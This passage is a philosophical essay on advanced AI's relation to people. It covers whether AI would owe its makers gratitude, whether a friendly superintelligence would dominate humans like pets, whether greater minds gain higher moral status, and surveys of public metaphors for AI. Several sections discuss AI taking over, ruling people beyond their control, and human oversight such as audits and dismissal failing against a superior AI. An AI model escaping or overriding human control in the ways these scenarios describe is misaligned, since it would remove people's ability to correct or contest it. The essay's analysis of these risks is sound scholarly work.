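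English objected to treating the relationship between parents and children as a debt, but she didn't mean that children may abandon their parents. If Max asks his neighbour Nina to collect his post while he is on holiday, he owes her a similar favour. Children never asked for their parents' sacrifices, so the sacrifices don't create debts of this kind. When things go well, the sacrifices lead to love and friendship, and grown children should help their parents as friends would, according to what the parents need and what the children can give. Those duties end if the friendship ends.

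No AI asked to be built, so on English's view it would not owe people for the resources they spent on it. People could appeal to friendship with an AI only if that friendship existed, and a company that had treated its AI purely as equipment would have little basis for claiming one.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that creators would owe more to such AIs than the AIs would owe to them. In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), they imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs its owner $10 a month to maintain. The owner decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to being killed, he calls it ungrateful, since it owes him its existence. Most readers will side with the robot, as they would with a child whose parents talked like that. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that we would owe such beings more than we owe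 human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and, to a large extent, for whether they were happy.

Having built AI gives people at most a weak special claim on it, and may give them heavy duties towards it. Their best claim is that an advanced AI ought not to kill or rob them, if it can understand and follow moral reasons. They would have this claim even if they hadn't built the AI, just as they have it on a stranger's children.

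### Would AI have any reason to honour a claim?

A valid claim can have no effect on the party it binds, as the Cherokee found. Knowing what your maker wanted also doesn't give you a reason to want it. People know that natural selection shaped sexual desire because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling they have let anyone down.

Sutton hopes that the way we raise AI will give it the motive. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview published in Japanese, he says that if we raise AI with trust and cooperation, it will learn to live alongside us, and that if we treat it as an adversary, it may have every reason to resist. Being treated well makes many people grateful, but children are born ready to become attached to whoever looks after them. Kindness might not make an AI grateful if it lacked this readiness.

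Self-interest could also give an AI a reason to look after people. If it builds its own successor, it might want that successor to follow a rule of looking after one's makers. The rule would help people only if the AI applied it to them as well, as with the shared laws that Hanson hopes will protect his retirees.

Developers can also try to train the motive in, as Moravec proposed for his tame superintelligences. But Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in a 2020 essay on designing AI that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a person, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than theirs, instead of making it a cheerful servant. An AI with that freedom could consider everything its makers had done for it and decide, as English did about parents, that it owed them nothing.

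## Pets and freedom

Comparisons with pets usually describe an AI that owes its makers nothing, yet grows fond of them and looks after them well. Marvin Minsky reportedly said this would happen "if we're lucky". The argument over these comparisons is mostly about whether that outcome would be good. Some people would be delighted by it, while others think it would be a disaster.

### Wozniak and his dog

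Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, told a technology forum in Austin, Texas, in June 2015 that robots would one day be in charge and would treat people roughly as people treat dogs. TIME's *Apple's Co-founder* reported that the idea had once frightened him, but that he had come to think it would "turn out really good for humans". He said that we want to be the family pet and "be taken care of all the time". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reported that he had started feeding his own dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

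Wozniak also argued that machines would be kind because they would realise that they needed us, they would know that they had to preserve nature, which includes us, and we were "the gods originally". These are weak forecasts. The first repeats Samuel Butler's argument about horses. The second would protect mosquitoes as much as people, and a small reserve of humans would satisfy it. The third assumes that an AI would feel grateful. Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* describes another interview in which he was much less sure, and said he didn't know whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on".

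In October 2025, Wozniak signed a statement asking governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists loss of freedom and dignity among the signatories' concerns, though Wozniak may have had other reasons for signing.

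Wozniak's judgement that a pet's life would be good doesn't depend on his forecasts. Suppose machines did look after us as well as he looks after his dog. He feeds the dog steak because of an idea he had about the golden rule. If he changed his mind, the dog would go back to dry food and could do nothing about it.

### Why a kind owner is still an owner

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that this is what is wrong with being a pet, however good the food. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on the work of Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism. Republicanism in this sense has nothing to do with any political party. It is a tradition that understands freedom as the condition of a citizen who has no master. The argument runs roughly like this:

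1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make.
2. Interference is arbitrary unless something forces the stronger party to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests.
3. Only those people's power to contest its decisions, and in the last resort to remove it, can force it to do so.
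4. People could not effectively contest the decisions of a superintelligence or remove it, because it could outwit them.
5. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people, even if it always treated them kindly.
6. People whom someone dominates are not free, so even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

The first step includes all three of Pettit's conditions of domination: a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices. These conditions concern what the stronger party can do, even if it never does it. One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and forbids her little except macaroons, but as a nineteenth-century husband he could forbid almost anything. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree even when she does as she likes. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to present-day AI, quotes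 another of his images, in which a person is free only if all the doors are open and there is no doorkeeper who could close one at will.

Many philosophers disagree. On the rival view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are unfree only when someone actually stops them. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version in which a powerful person reduces our freedom to the extent that he is *likely* to interfere. Suppose a friendly AI has a one in a thousand chance of ever interfering with someone. Carter and Kramer could say that she has lost almost none of her freedom, while a republican would say that she has a master. Anyone who sides with Carter and Kramer can reject Sparrow's conclusion without knowing anything about AI.

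Sparrow supports the republican view by describing how people behave around power. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Citizens of a good republic can do so even if one is rich and the other poor. Sparrow thinks we could not pass the test with a superintelligence, because we would have a strong reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. He says anyone who has lived or worked under someone who could "mess with you at their whim" will recognise the habit of trying to guess what that person wants. This habit is a real harm, though it might fade if the AI went for centuries without harming anyone. Sparrow replies that people would still know they survived only because the machines allowed it.

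### Could people keep a say?

Sparrow thinks that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that the government has to justify itself to the citizens and loses its power if they aren't convinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service that takes orders from a parliament, and Sparrow grants that this comparison has some merit. But an AI that consulted us out of politeness could stop at any time.

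No individual can overthrow a government, or defend herself if all her neighbours gang up on her. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that this makes republican freedom impossible, because everyone is always at the mercy of everyone else. Republicans usually reply that an unorganised crowd is not an agent, so it has no will to impose. Whether or not that reply saves Pettit's theory of freedom, it does little to show that people could be free under a superintelligence, which would be an organised agent from the start.

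A parliament that hands interest rates to a central bank gives up day-to-day control to people who know more than it does, but it can watch the results, question the governor and take the powers back. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that contesting a decision requires being able to tell that it was arbitrary, which citizens might not be able to do with a superintelligence. Rost judges an imagined superintelligent authority by six standards, including accountability and the possibility of correcting it, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these, but that domination under a permanent gap in ability needs new political theory. He also warns that normally independent safeguards, such as audits and the power to dismiss, would weaken together, because each relies on people being able to see what the AI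 is doing.

### An AI that would never want to harm people

Suppose engineers could guarantee that an AI would never want to act against us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he doesn't think the guarantee would make us free. The AI could still "eat" us if it wanted to, so we would depend on its wishes even though they would never change.

He thinks that our freedom would be safe only if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He has three doubts about this. Something with such limits on its desires may not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. We probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. If we did, but had described our interests wrongly, the mistake would be permanent.

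The first doubt helps Sparrow's opponents more than it helps him, because in Pettit's theory only agents can dominate. A dam above a village can kill everyone in it without being their master. If an AI with fixed desires were not an agent, it would be dangerous in the same way, and Sparrow would need some other objection to it.

But whoever built the dam or controlled its gates might dominate the village. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI that faithfully pursues human goals will pursue the goals of particular humans, who may be thoughtless or malicious. If only a few people controlled such an AI, they would have more power over everyone else than any present technology gives. These few would be everyone else's masters, and making the AI more obedient would only increase their power.

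Sparrow concludes that trying to make AI friendly is a "distraction". He argues that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people need to reconsider whether to do it at all. He allows that we should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but calls the prospect a "threat rather than promise". He also suspects that researchers overlook domination partly because powerful companies and rich donors pay for their work. This funding might explain why few of them discuss domination, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to work on friendliness.

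"Distraction" is too strong. A republican can think Nora is unfree and still be glad that her husband isn't violent. If some company is going to build a superintelligence whatever philosophers say, it matters a great deal whether the result is friendly. Sparrow's argument works better against people who think a friendly superintelligence would be worth risking extinction for.

### Luck's reply about God

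Morgan Luck, another philosopher, uses air travel to explain why the best case matters so much. People board planes although a few crash, because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after several traumatic days, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Similarly, if Sparrow is right that even friendly AI would be bad for us, we can decide against superintelligence without estimating any probabilities. Luck adds that this holds only if the alternatives are no worse, since people might well board the hijacked plane to escape a war.

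Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument and then replaces the AI with God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want God to exist.
4. Therefore we should not want God to exist.

Luck's God knows everything, can do anything, and is perfectly good because nothing irrational influences what he does. Luck takes this description from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, but the argument only requires God to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI. It applies even if God never intervenes in the world, as long as he could. Luck aims the argument at "pro-theists", people who would like God to exist whether or not they believe in him. If they accept Sparrow's reasoning about AI, they have to find a difference between God and the AI that keeps the reasoning from applying to God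 as well.

Luck goes through Sparrow's main points looking for a difference between God and a superintelligence. God's goodness doesn't provide one, because Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit likewise counts it as domination when someone acts on their own idea of what is good for you and gives yours less weight. Nor does it matter whether God consults us. He might consider our preferences before flooding the world, but we could no more remove him from power, or look him in the eye as equals, than we could a superintelligence.

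Luck argues that an AI might be an agent even if it could not want to harm us. A perfectly good God can't want to do anything immoral, yet believers don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. This argument weakens Sparrow's first doubt about fixed desires, but it also means we can't deny that such an AI would be anyone's master just by comparing it to a dam, which isn't an agent.

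After finding no difference, Luck asks whether we should want complete freedom. He describes two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves. In both, they become decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Only the second AI dominates people, but the second future is clearly better.

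Luck therefore revises the first premise. In his version, we should want "optimal freedom", which means being free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The right kind of dominator would leave us as much freedom as possible and would weigh every intervention against the freedom it took away. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

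The story about the aliens shows that someone should be able to stop people from committing an atrocity, but not that this someone must be beyond everyone's control. A court in which people and aliens both had a say could forbid the attack without being anyone's master. Luck could answer that his story contains no such court, and that an uncontrolled rescuer is better than none. That is a reason for accepting domination in an emergency, which Sparrow had more or less conceded, but it doesn't make it harmless for an AI to hold such power over people who are attacking nobody.

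### Which premise should go?

Sparrow could keep every premise and accept what follows about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel expressed a similar attitude in 1997, when he wrote that he hoped there was no God because he didn't want the universe to be like that. Luck accepts that being dominated makes us unfree, but rejects the claim that we should want as much freedom as we can get. Wozniak could reject the same claim and say that being looked after matters more to him than having more freedom. Or he could side with Carter and Kramer against the second premise, and say that a pet whose owner never interferes is free enough.

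Luck also sets aside a difference between God and AI. God is good by definition, but an AI's goodness would depend on the work of its developers, who might fail without knowing it. This doesn't affect whether we should be glad if a perfectly friendly superintelligence existed, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build one. Luck says he isn't confident an AI would be the right kind of agent.

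Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) replied directly to Luck in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*. They call his approach highly problematic if people grasp how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. The second claim is easy to support, because Luck's case for accepting domination depends on the AI exercising it for the right reasons, and people who couldn't follow the AI's reasons would have to trust that they were right.

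People might judge an advanced AI by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do. A patient can trust a doctor on this basis without knowing medicine. But Rost notes that Raz meant cases where people can still assess how well the authority performs. If an AI promised to end malaria, people could tell whether it had, but they might not know what it had prevented them from doing in the meantime.

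### What pets actually live with

Sparrow uses only one feature of a pet's life, the owner's power to interfere at will. Real pets endure more than that. In most countries they are property, and their owners may sell them or give them away. Owners decide when the animal may go outside and whether it may have young, and in many places they may have a healthy animal killed. Breeders have given pugs and bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

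A benevolent AI need not do any of this, so the word "pet" can make the outcome sound worse than Sparrow's argument shows it to be. Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog argued about this in connection with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds look after people in great comfort. One commenter described the humans as beloved pets and added that pets can also be "abused or spayed". Another replied that this amounts to denying that the owner is benevolent.

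That answer works for abuse but less well for spaying. Most people who have a cat spayed are fond of it and think they are protecting its health or preventing kittens that nobody will look after. An AI that worried about overcrowding might take a similar view of people and be just as fond of them. Benevolence rules out cruelty, but it still lets the stronger party decide what is good for the weaker one.

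The second commenter also pointed out that people often give up control, such as when they board a plane. But passengers choose to board, and the pilot is accountable to an airline and to the law. The people in Banks's novels have no comparable safeguards. In the first commenter's example, the only penalty for a Mind that searches people's memories without their consent is a rude nickname from the other Minds.

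Courts can punish a cruel owner, just as they can overrule a human guardian, but a pet can't go to a judge as Britney Spears did. In 2018, lawyers in Oregon sued on behalf of a horse named Justice to recover the cost of his care. His owner had already pleaded guilty to neglecting him, but the courts dismissed the lawsuit because a horse cannot sue.

### Citizens who need feeding

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think animals could depend on people without belonging to them. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that people brought domesticated animals into human society and bred them to rely on it, so people owe them citizenship in the societies where they live. A dog would have a right to stay there, to medical care and to legal protection, and governments would have to count its interests as part of the public good. It couldn't vote, but people who knew it well could work out what it wanted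 and speak for it. The model comes from the disability movement, which has shown that people with severe intellectual disabilities can express preferences and take part in decisions with help from someone they trust.

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue partly against Gary Francione, who wants people to stop breeding domesticated animals so that they die out, because he thinks animals so dependent on humans can never have a proper life. They reply that needing help is not undignified. Everyone needs it at some time, and the indignity comes from how others respond. Under their proposal, a dog would still need someone to feed it every day, but that person couldn't sell it, breed it for its looks or have it killed for convenience, and could be taken to court for neglecting it.

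People could likewise rely on AI for food and medicine and still have secure rights and a say in how they lived. So when Wozniak says he wants to be taken care of all the time, that doesn't mean he wants an owner. The proposal also shows that Sparrow has to base his case on the AI's unchecked power, since needing the AI would not by itself make it people's master.

The proposal in *Zoopolis* wouldn't remove that power, however. Humans would grant the animals citizenship, interpret their wishes and run the courts, and could revoke the citizenship. It would protect a dog from its keeper, but not from humanity as a whole. If people's rights existed only because a superintelligence upheld them, people would be in the same position as those dogs, and Sparrow would still call them unfree.

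### Would an AI keep people at all?

Neither Sparrow nor Luck tries to show that an AI would want to keep people. They ask whether a comfortable life under its power would be good enough, and the comparison with pets is useful for that question. Even a much-loved pet owns nothing and decides almost nothing, so a promise to look after people well leaves out their economic and political status. (Whether people's interests would matter as much as a superintelligence's is a separate dispute about moral rank.)

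An animal becomes a pet only after someone decides to keep it, so a forecast that we will be AI's pets assumes without evidence that AI will decide to keep us. Dogs descend from wolves that people took into their homes, and people wiped out the other wolves across much of Europe. Claude Shannon compared us to dogs, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI would keep us like dogs or wipe us out like those wolves.

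*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a different reason why an AI might keep people. In its model, a selfish superintelligence acts like a far-sighted autocrat. It wants things that people produce, so hurting them would hurt its own long-run interests, and it may even nurture them. It might limit its own power, for example by promising to take only a fixed share, so that people would produce more. The paper warns that designing an AI to care only about the short term, which is meant as a safety measure, could backfire because the AI would have less reason for restraint.

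The owner in this model is more like a farmer with a dairy herd than a family with a spaniel. As with Butler's horses, people would be safe only while they were worth keeping. A family keeps its spaniel out of affection, and Wozniak doesn't think anybody knows how to build affection into a machine yet. In a CNN interview before Apple's fiftieth anniversary in 2026, he said he had seen no sign that we understand the brain well enough to make a machine that "cares about things" or wants to help others (Thubron, *Steve Wozniak says he's "disappointed a lot" by AI*).

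## Whether greater minds would have higher moral status

A loving owner still puts her own interests ahead of her dog's, and many people who would never hurt a dog eat chicken. People usually explain why humans count for more than animals by pointing to what humans can do, such as reason, plan a life or tell right from wrong. Advanced AI might do all of this better than we can. According to ABC Color, Geoffrey Hinton said at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider them worthy of rights.

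His listeners could finish the argument for themselves. It goes roughly like this:

1. People have higher moral status than chickens.
2. They have it because of their greater mental capacities.
3. Advanced AI may exceed people in those capacities as far as people exceed chickens.
4. AI would therefore have higher moral status than people.
5. AI would therefore be entitled to treat people as people treat chickens.

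People who use the comparison often add a forecast, that AI *will* treat us like chickens, which needs different evidence.

Hinton himself doubts the second step. At the same festival, he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, because people may soon no longer be the most intelligent. Losing the top position doesn't show that the principle is false. But people who abandon a ranking as soon as they lose first place probably accepted it only because it favored them.

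### Is there anything above a person?

Moral status might work like the right to vote. A citizen gets a vote at 18 and doesn't get a second one at 40 for having become wiser. On a threshold view of moral status, everyone with the capacities of a person has full status, and nobody can have more. Step 4 then fails, because an AI whose capacities far exceeded the threshold would still have only the same moral status as us.

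The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued for a ceiling of this kind in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), though he was writing about genetically enhanced people, not AI. He thought that strengthening capacities such as acting for reasons and answering to one another for what we do would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ greatly in these capacities, and we don't conclude that those who have more of them have more rights.

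One difficulty is that accountability also comes in degrees below the threshold. A trained dog is a little accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when she calls and not to bite her friends. Beings who almost never broke a promise or deceived themselves might see us much as we see the dog, and ask why the threshold should be set just low enough to include us.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right about simple improvements. But he adds that human self-awareness seems to have emerged from improvements in abilities animals already had, and that further improvements might produce something new again. His candidates include a kind of free will that people only think they have, and the ability to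 feel someone else's experiences directly while reflecting on them. Beings with such capacities might stand above a second threshold of moral status, where they would presumably all be equal.

McMahan asks when it would be permissible to kill one innocent being to save others from murder. Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others. If those others were supra-persons, he suggests, saving 950 or 900 might be enough. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures, a supra-person has at most about twice our protection, a much smaller gap than the one between us and chickens, which people kill for a slightly better dinner.

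The figures are also weaker evidence for higher status than they seem. McMahan supposes that supra-persons live much longer than we do and get more out of life, so saving 900 of them might save more good years than saving 1,000 of us. A reader could accept his numbers for that reason, without believing that supra-persons have higher status. McMahan says that his speculations prove nothing, though he finds the idea that nothing could ever outrank us "too congenial to be true".

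On a graded view, status rises with capacity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, for example, thinks that a being's interests should count for more the higher its status, so the same pain matters more in a being of higher status. AI could then rank above us, but step 5 still wouldn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chicken has a twentieth of a person's status. It loses 100 units of well-being by living in a crowded shed, and a diner gains 1 unit by eating its meat instead of beans. Weighted by status, the chicken's loss counts as 5, which is still more than the diner's gain. By the same arithmetic, an AI could have twenty times our status and still have no right to do to us what we do to chickens.

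### If intellect was never the point

The second step already faces an objection from human cases. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities have mental capacities no higher than a chimpanzee's. If capacity determined status, their moral status would be no higher than a chimpanzee's either, which almost nobody accepts. McMahan thinks no one has yet explained how we can believe it is acceptable to sacrifice the chimpanzee but not the human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that some critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive.

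Someone could argue that all human beings have full moral status simply because they are human, so greater intelligence would not give an AI higher status than ours. But this view could also deny equal status to an AI whose mind was just like ours, because it wasn't human. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls that "noxious bigotry".

The philosopher Peter Singer rejects the ranking of minds instead. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that a being's interests matter morally if it can suffer or enjoy its life, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. The same amount of pain is as bad in a chicken as in a professor. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people. On Singer's view, we are wrong to treat chickens as we do, and an AI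 would be wrong to treat us the same way.

Singer does think, however, that death is worse for some animals than for others, because a person usually has plans that death would cut short, while a chicken has few or none. By the same reasoning, an AI with plans for the next thousand years might lose more by being destroyed than a person would by dying. It could then have the stronger claim to rescue, even if we gave its interests no extra weight.

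### Outweighed without being outranked

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish "super-patients", which have higher moral status than humans, from "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Super-beneficiaries are much like the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss super-beneficiaries because the argument about them requires only that digital minds could have at least the same moral status as humans. Such minds might need fewer resources to live, or think thousands of times faster than humans and so fit many years of experience into one. Engineers might also make them capable of pleasures that no human brain can produce.

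Suppose, as they do, that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. One way to compare the claims is to multiply the number of beings by the months of life each would gain and by each one's status. The super-patient in the last row is a hypothetical AI that needs as much energy as a person but has 120 times the status.

| Who gets the energy | Number | Months of life each | Status of each | Total claim |
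|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digital minds | 10 | 12 | 1 | 120 |
| A super-patient | 1 | 1 | 120 | 120 |

The digital minds and the super-patient have equally strong claims to the energy, but for different reasons, and in other situations we would have to treat them differently. If a person and one of the ten digital minds faced the same hour of pain, and we could spare only one, it would be fair to toss a coin. If the choice were between the person and the super-patient, we would have to spare the super-patient every time.

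*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating a single mind that outweighs a person with a crowd of minds that does so collectively. Shulman and Bostrom do count fast reproduction among the ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. A city has a stronger claim to a reservoir than a village, but no individual resident of the city has a stronger claim than a villager. The example in the table doesn't depend on a crowd, though, because a single digital mind could live for ten years on the same energy.

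A simple utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, would give such minds everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Many other moral views don't go that far. On these views, a stranger isn't entitled to your house just because they would enjoy it more than you do. But some widely accepted rules could still become disastrous for people. If digital minds multiplied quickly, a government basic income paid equally to every mind would fall below what a human needs to live, and giving every mind a vote would soon make people a tiny minority of voters.

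Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Because digital minds would make the world so rich, humans might also find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves. The hard part is stopping either side from breaking the agreement later, as the Spaniards broke theirs with their allies in Mexico.

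### An AI that might feel nothing

All of this assumes that AI has experiences that matter morally. If it has none, steps 4 and 5 don't apply. A calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it has higher moral status than we do. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI without any conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, however human its behaviour. Others disagree, including Geoffrey Lee, who imagines aliens whose nonconscious states serve the same functions as our conscious ones and argues that those states would matter just as much.

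We may not be able to tell which kind of AI we have built. Schwitzgebel says an AI has "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it might be a person and also reasonable to think it might fall far short. Suppose a type of robot has a 15% chance of being a person. In a fire, six of these robots are in one room and five people are in another, and rescuers can reach only one room. If the rescuers weight the robots by that chance, the six count as 0.9 of a person, so they should save the people. By the same weighting, 100 robots would count as 15 people, so the rescuers should save the robots and let the five people die.

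Schwitzgebel finds this weighting unsatisfactory because it makes the robots second-class citizens if they are persons, and lets five people die for the sake of machines if they aren't.

Higher status would make matters worse. If being conscious would give such a robot ten times a person's status, a single robot would count as 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 people. Rescuers would then have to save it before a person, even though it probably wasn't conscious. If Buchanan is right about the ceiling, it could never count for more than 0.15 of a person. So the dispute over thresholds would matter in practice long before anyone was sure that an AI could feel.

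Schwitzgebel leaves open whether moral status has a ceiling. He asks whether we should save a superhuman AI before ourselves, as we would save a baby before a dog, or regard ourselves as its equals. Some AIs would be hard to rank. An AI capable of enormous pleasure but no thought would have higher status than us on some theories but wouldn't be a person on others. He proposes that nobody should build AI whose moral status is unclear, but he doubts that companies and governments would give up the benefits.

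### What might a superintelligence think of us?

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge people. He lists eight principles that such an AI might hold and rates his confidence in each. He has high confidence that it would protect beings whose sentience is in doubt, and that it would put its own needs above ours. He has low confidence that greater sentience would make it more moral, or that it would give its makers special treatment.

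The method can't support a forecast. Van Belle says the principles lack empirical evidence, and calls his confidence levels "subjective and tentative". Some of the principles he rates highly also conflict. An AI that protected every possibly sentient being and also put its own needs first would have to choose between the two whenever it wanted land that people lived on, and Van Belle doesn't explain how. He is right, though, not to assume that intelligence, sentience and morality rise together.

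He is also highly confident that a superintelligence would treat us roughly as it hoped its own successors would treat it. We could already treat animals by the same rule, since we may be building our own superiors, yet we still kill tens of billions of chickens a year. A successor might also ignore how its predecessor had behaved.

Van Belle's paper includes a sample scorecard in which he grades humanity's part in creating superintelligence. He gives the highest mark to financial investment and a poor one to the purposes of AI systems. The high mark would help us mainly if the AI felt it owed its makers something, which he thinks is unlikely.

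### From rank to treatment

If AI did have higher moral status than people, that might entitle it to be rescued before us, but not to rule us. We may have good reason to save a surgeon first from a sinking ship, but that doesn't oblige us to obey her. Republican political theorists would object to an AI's unchecked power over us however much its interests counted. An AI might also be mistaken about its own status, or know the truth and not act on it.

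People's treatment of animals doesn't follow the animals' mental capacities very closely. Pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs, but people in most Western countries eat pigs and keep dogs as pets. Killing a cow is a crime in Uttar Pradesh but legal in Texas, although cows have the same kind of mind in both places. People's moral beliefs don't reliably determine how they treat animals either. Many people sincerely think that animal suffering matters but still eat meat from factory farms, which psychologists call the "meat paradox".

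An AI might also treat us differently from how its beliefs about our moral status would suggest. One that believed every human had full moral status might harm us anyway, just as most burglars take things they know belong to someone else. Another might rank us far below itself but leave us alone because we had nothing it wanted. Tests of how today's models rank people and animals may give some idea of what an AI would believe, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do.

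Farmers keep chickens in crowded sheds because it makes eggs and meat cheaper and the chickens can't stop them, not because they have worked out a chicken's moral status. Anyone who uses this to predict how an AI would treat people would have to say what the AI could get from us, or from the land we live on, more easily by ignoring our suffering. An AI could treat us this way without having higher moral status than we do, or feeling anything.

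## How the comparisons affect the people who hear them

Hinton's remark about chickens could frighten a listener even if the reasoning behind it fails. A comparison can change what people believe about AI, how they feel about it and which laws they support. Psychologists can measure these effects with surveys and experiments, but the results aren't evidence of how an advanced AI would treat anyone.

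### Twelve thousand metaphors

People who choose their own comparison for AI rarely pick one used by writers on AI's long-term future. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …". The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. About 1,000 took part each month from May 2023 to August 2024, except for four months with no survey data. The full sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers excluded some answers, including 276 that looked written by ChatGPT, leaving 11,790 metaphors.

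Software sorted most of the answers into 50 groups by meaning, and the researchers then merged these by hand into 20. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of them. These are some of the groups:

| AI is like | Share of answers | A typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | A very smart calculator |
| A brain | 10% | An extra brain that helps solve problems |
| A search engine | 9% | Google, but with the answer picked out |
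| An assistant | 8% | A helper who sometimes makes mistakes |
| A child | 4% | A child who learns from those around it |
| An animal | 2% | A dog learning tricks |
| A life form | 2% | A plant that keeps growing |
| A god | 1% | A god who knows everything |
| A thief | 0.5% | Someone who passes off others' work as original |

Comparisons to animals, life forms and gods together make up about one answer in 20. The animal comparisons often reverse the roles in Claude Shannon's remark, with AI as the dog and a person as its trainer. One participant called AI a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, which is close to Hinton's tiger cub. People who compared AI to a god didn't always mean it as praise. One described a deity with enough data to make decisions on a grand scale but without the empathy and morality to make them fair.

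These numbers don't show that Americans expect to stay in charge, because the question was about how AI works, not what will happen to people. Most participants probably had the chatbots of the time in mind. Someone can think ChatGPT is like a calculator and still fear that a later system will treat us like ants. Teenagers use similar images. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, 332 students most often compared generative AI to a source of knowledge such as a library (18.4%), a human or brain (17.8%), a teacher (12.3%) or an assistant (12.0%).

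Cheng's team also used software to score each metaphor for warmth, competence and how human-like it made AI sound. For the last of these, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The average warmth score rose by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher, an assistant or a god became more common, and comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less common.

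Different people answered each month, so these trends don't show that any individual changed their mind. The scores are also crude. The software gave "It grinds my gears" a positive score for warmth and "Like an imaginary friend" a negative one. Mistakes like these matter less in an average of about 1,000 answers, as long as the software makes them at about the same rate every month.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more and were more willing to use it, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. But metaphors explained only a small part of the differences in trust. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation, the 20 groups of metaphors for another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness for another 6%.

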